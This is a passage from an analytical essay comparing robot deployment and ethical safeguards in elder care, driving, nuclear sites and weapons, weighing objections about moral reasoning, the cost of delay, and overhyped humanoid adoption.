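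Another proposed cause is that harms are rare or diffuse. Rarity alone cannot explain much, because pedestrian deaths caused by automated cars are very rare, yet the crash in Tempe led to a federal investigation and helped to end Uber's programme. A diffuse harm, such as a robot nagging a resident slightly too often for two years, includes no single event that would prompt an investigation. Records can prompt action even without such an event. Although nobody had been hurt, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars over violations involving school buses, because the school district had recorded them. No comparable system records how often care robots ignore refusals.

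Sárosi's review found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Such delays don't always speed up deployment, and Interact Analysis names missing safety standards as a key barrier to putting humanoids among people. A delay keeps a robot out if it needs approval first, as on a nuclear site, but leaves the people around it unprotected if the maker can sell it until somebody objects.

Finally, makers may be too far removed from the people their robots affect. A care home or relative usually buys the robot that a resident lives with. Shim and Arkin started from the problem of carers misunderstanding patients, but the rules they wrote mostly corrected the patients. None of the four experts who checked the rehabilitation robot's rules was chosen to represent its patients. These examples are suggestive, but a proper test would compare robots designed with and without input from the people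 they serve.

The four domains differ in ways that help to separate these causes:

| Domain | Who records harm | What stands between the robot and its use | Who can hold the maker or operator to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elder care | Care staff or relatives, with little on refusals or privacy | Mostly standards for physical safety | Residents and relatives, if they find out |
| Driving | Operators, police, insurers and federal investigators | Permits in some states, with recalls afterwards | Regulators and crash victims |
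| Nuclear sites | Site operators, under inspection | A safety case that inspectors can reject | The regulator |
| Weapons | Armed forces, mostly in secret | Reviews by the armed forces' own governments | Mostly those same governments |

The best public evidence that robots behave acceptably comes from driving and nuclear sites, where outsiders can see the records and stop the machines. Philosophers disagree about ethics in all four domains, so their disagreement cannot explain the difference. Access to records and outside authority are more plausible explanations, but the harms in driving and nuclear work are also mainly physical, which makes them easier to measure than humiliation. Four domains are too few to tell these explanations apart.

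### Whether robots need to reason about ethics

Some philosophers would reject the premise of the 2021 claim. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined the reasons researchers give for building robots with moral reasoning, such as preventing harm, earning public trust, stopping people from misusing robots, and learning more about human morality. They found none convincing and argued that companies should not develop such robots for sale until someone offers better reasons.

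They argue that a robot that avoids hurting people is a safe robot, and that calling it moral only adds confusion. They add that a robot can work in a morally charged place without having a moral role. For example, a cart that carries drugs through a hospital makes none of the life-and-death decisions around it. If a job does require moral judgement, they would give that part to a person, who can also take responsibility for it.

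The Andersons and Winfield were among those who published replies. The Andersons still argue mainly that programmers cannot foresee every situation. The two sides differ on how much the medicine robot should decide. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could have it report every refusal to a nurse and decide nothing. That would work on a well-staffed ward, but less well at night or in a private home with no nurse. The Andersons' robot would handle more refusals alone, but it could apply its principle wrongly with nobody there to correct it.

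The critics are right that many robots need no moral reasoning. BMW's barriers protected workers better than a principle in the robot's software would have. The critics are also right to worry that a company could call its robot a moral agent to avoid blame for its own design. But accountability has not always worked well without moral robots either. In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged the test driver and not Uber.

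Even if the critics are right, part of the 2021 claim still holds. A robot that leaves every ethical decision to a nurse still has to detect that a patient has refused before it can report this, and it has to stop asking the patient while it waits for the nurse. Both count as ethical capabilities here because a robot can have them by following fixed rules, and researchers have hardly tested them with patients. The dispute is therefore more about planning than perception.

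### The cost of delay

A different objection is that holding robots back can kill people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the futures they simulated, waiting led to more deaths, and in some it led to hundreds of thousands more. An important reason was that they assumed cars would improve faster once in use.

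By Waymo's own comparison, its cars had about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. At that rate, a new ethical requirement that prevented 100 million miles of driving, roughly Waymo's mileage in the first half of 2026, would have caused about 310 extra injury crashes. With the lower human crash rate from the insurers' study, the number would be about 80, which is still a lot of harm for a requirement that achieved little.

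The argument is strong for that fleet but depends on three conditions. First, the robot has to be safer than what it replaces, which outsiders have shown for very few robots. Second, it has to actually replace something more dangerous. A Waymo trip that replaces a train journey may add risk, and a home robot that folds towels saves hardly any lives. Third, the requirement has to cause a long delay. Waymo changed its school-bus software without taking its whole fleet off the road. Violations continued after the update, so the quick fix seems to have been inadequate at first.

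Rushing deployment can also delay it. Uber and Cruise both lost their automated-car programmes after crashes that exposed bad design or dishonest reporting. If automated cars are safer in the long run, those failures may have led to more deaths by setting back two competitors and damaging public trust.

Nuclear sites are the other place where delay clearly hurts people, because workers still receive radiation doses in jobs that a robot might do. In elder care, trials have mostly measured small improvements in mood and engagement, so residents would lose little by waiting a few months for tests of whether a robot recognises refusals. Supporters of autonomous weapons can argue that greater precision would spare civilians, but they have no public record like Waymo's to support an estimate of how many.

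### Whether deployment has been exaggerated

The claim also fails if robots are spreading more slowly than its supporters think, and the humanoid market gives good reason for doubt. China had more than 140 humanoid manufacturers and 330 models in 2025, and Fortune reports that the government publicly warned of a bubble. Interact Analysis does not expect a commercial turning point until after 2032. It adds that humanoids still struggle to combine autonomy, a reasonable return on investment and the ability to do several jobs.

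This objection applies to technical ability as well as sales. IROS's call for papers compared the ability to build robots for daily life with the ability to build ethical ones. If nobody can yet build a humanoid that does housework reliably, the first ability is also weak. A robot that completes 56% of its chores and cannot recognise a refusal falls short in both respects.

The objection is strong against predictions about humanoids, but it doesn't apply to all deployment. Hundreds of thousands of people a week ride in driverless cars, and armies use large numbers of drones with some autonomy. Slow deployment is also useful only if somebody uses the time. Prices are falling quickly. The average cost of humanoids from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000), according to the Hindustan Times. If the robots also become reliable enough, care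 homes could buy them much faster than researchers can run a trial like the one in 28 Australian nursing homes.

### The four domains compared

The evidence for the gap is strongest in elder care. Companion robots are already used with people who have dementia, and 1X is taking orders for a home robot that a remote operator will sometimes control. Yet the trials have not measured consent, refusal or privacy as a main outcome, and the benchmarks for AI models barely test whether a robot can recognize them. The evidence that tests are missing is stronger than the evidence that deployment is fast, because none of the sales figures above counts care robots separately, and the autonomous care robots that could do the most harm are still few.

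The gap may be larger for weapons. Armed forces use autonomous navigation and tracking in combat, while published ethical software for weapons has stayed in simulation since Arkin's 2009 prototype. But secrecy hides tests and failures, so the evidence for a gap is weaker here than for other robots.

Driving supports only a narrow version of the claim that deployment has moved faster. Waymo's cars have become common and seem to injure fewer people than human drivers do, so deployment has not moved faster than their ability to avoid crashes. But the cars were deployed before they could behave properly around school buses, which the company discovered on public roads with children present. The nuclear industry supports the claim least, because operators there mostly keep a person in control until they can justify doing otherwise.
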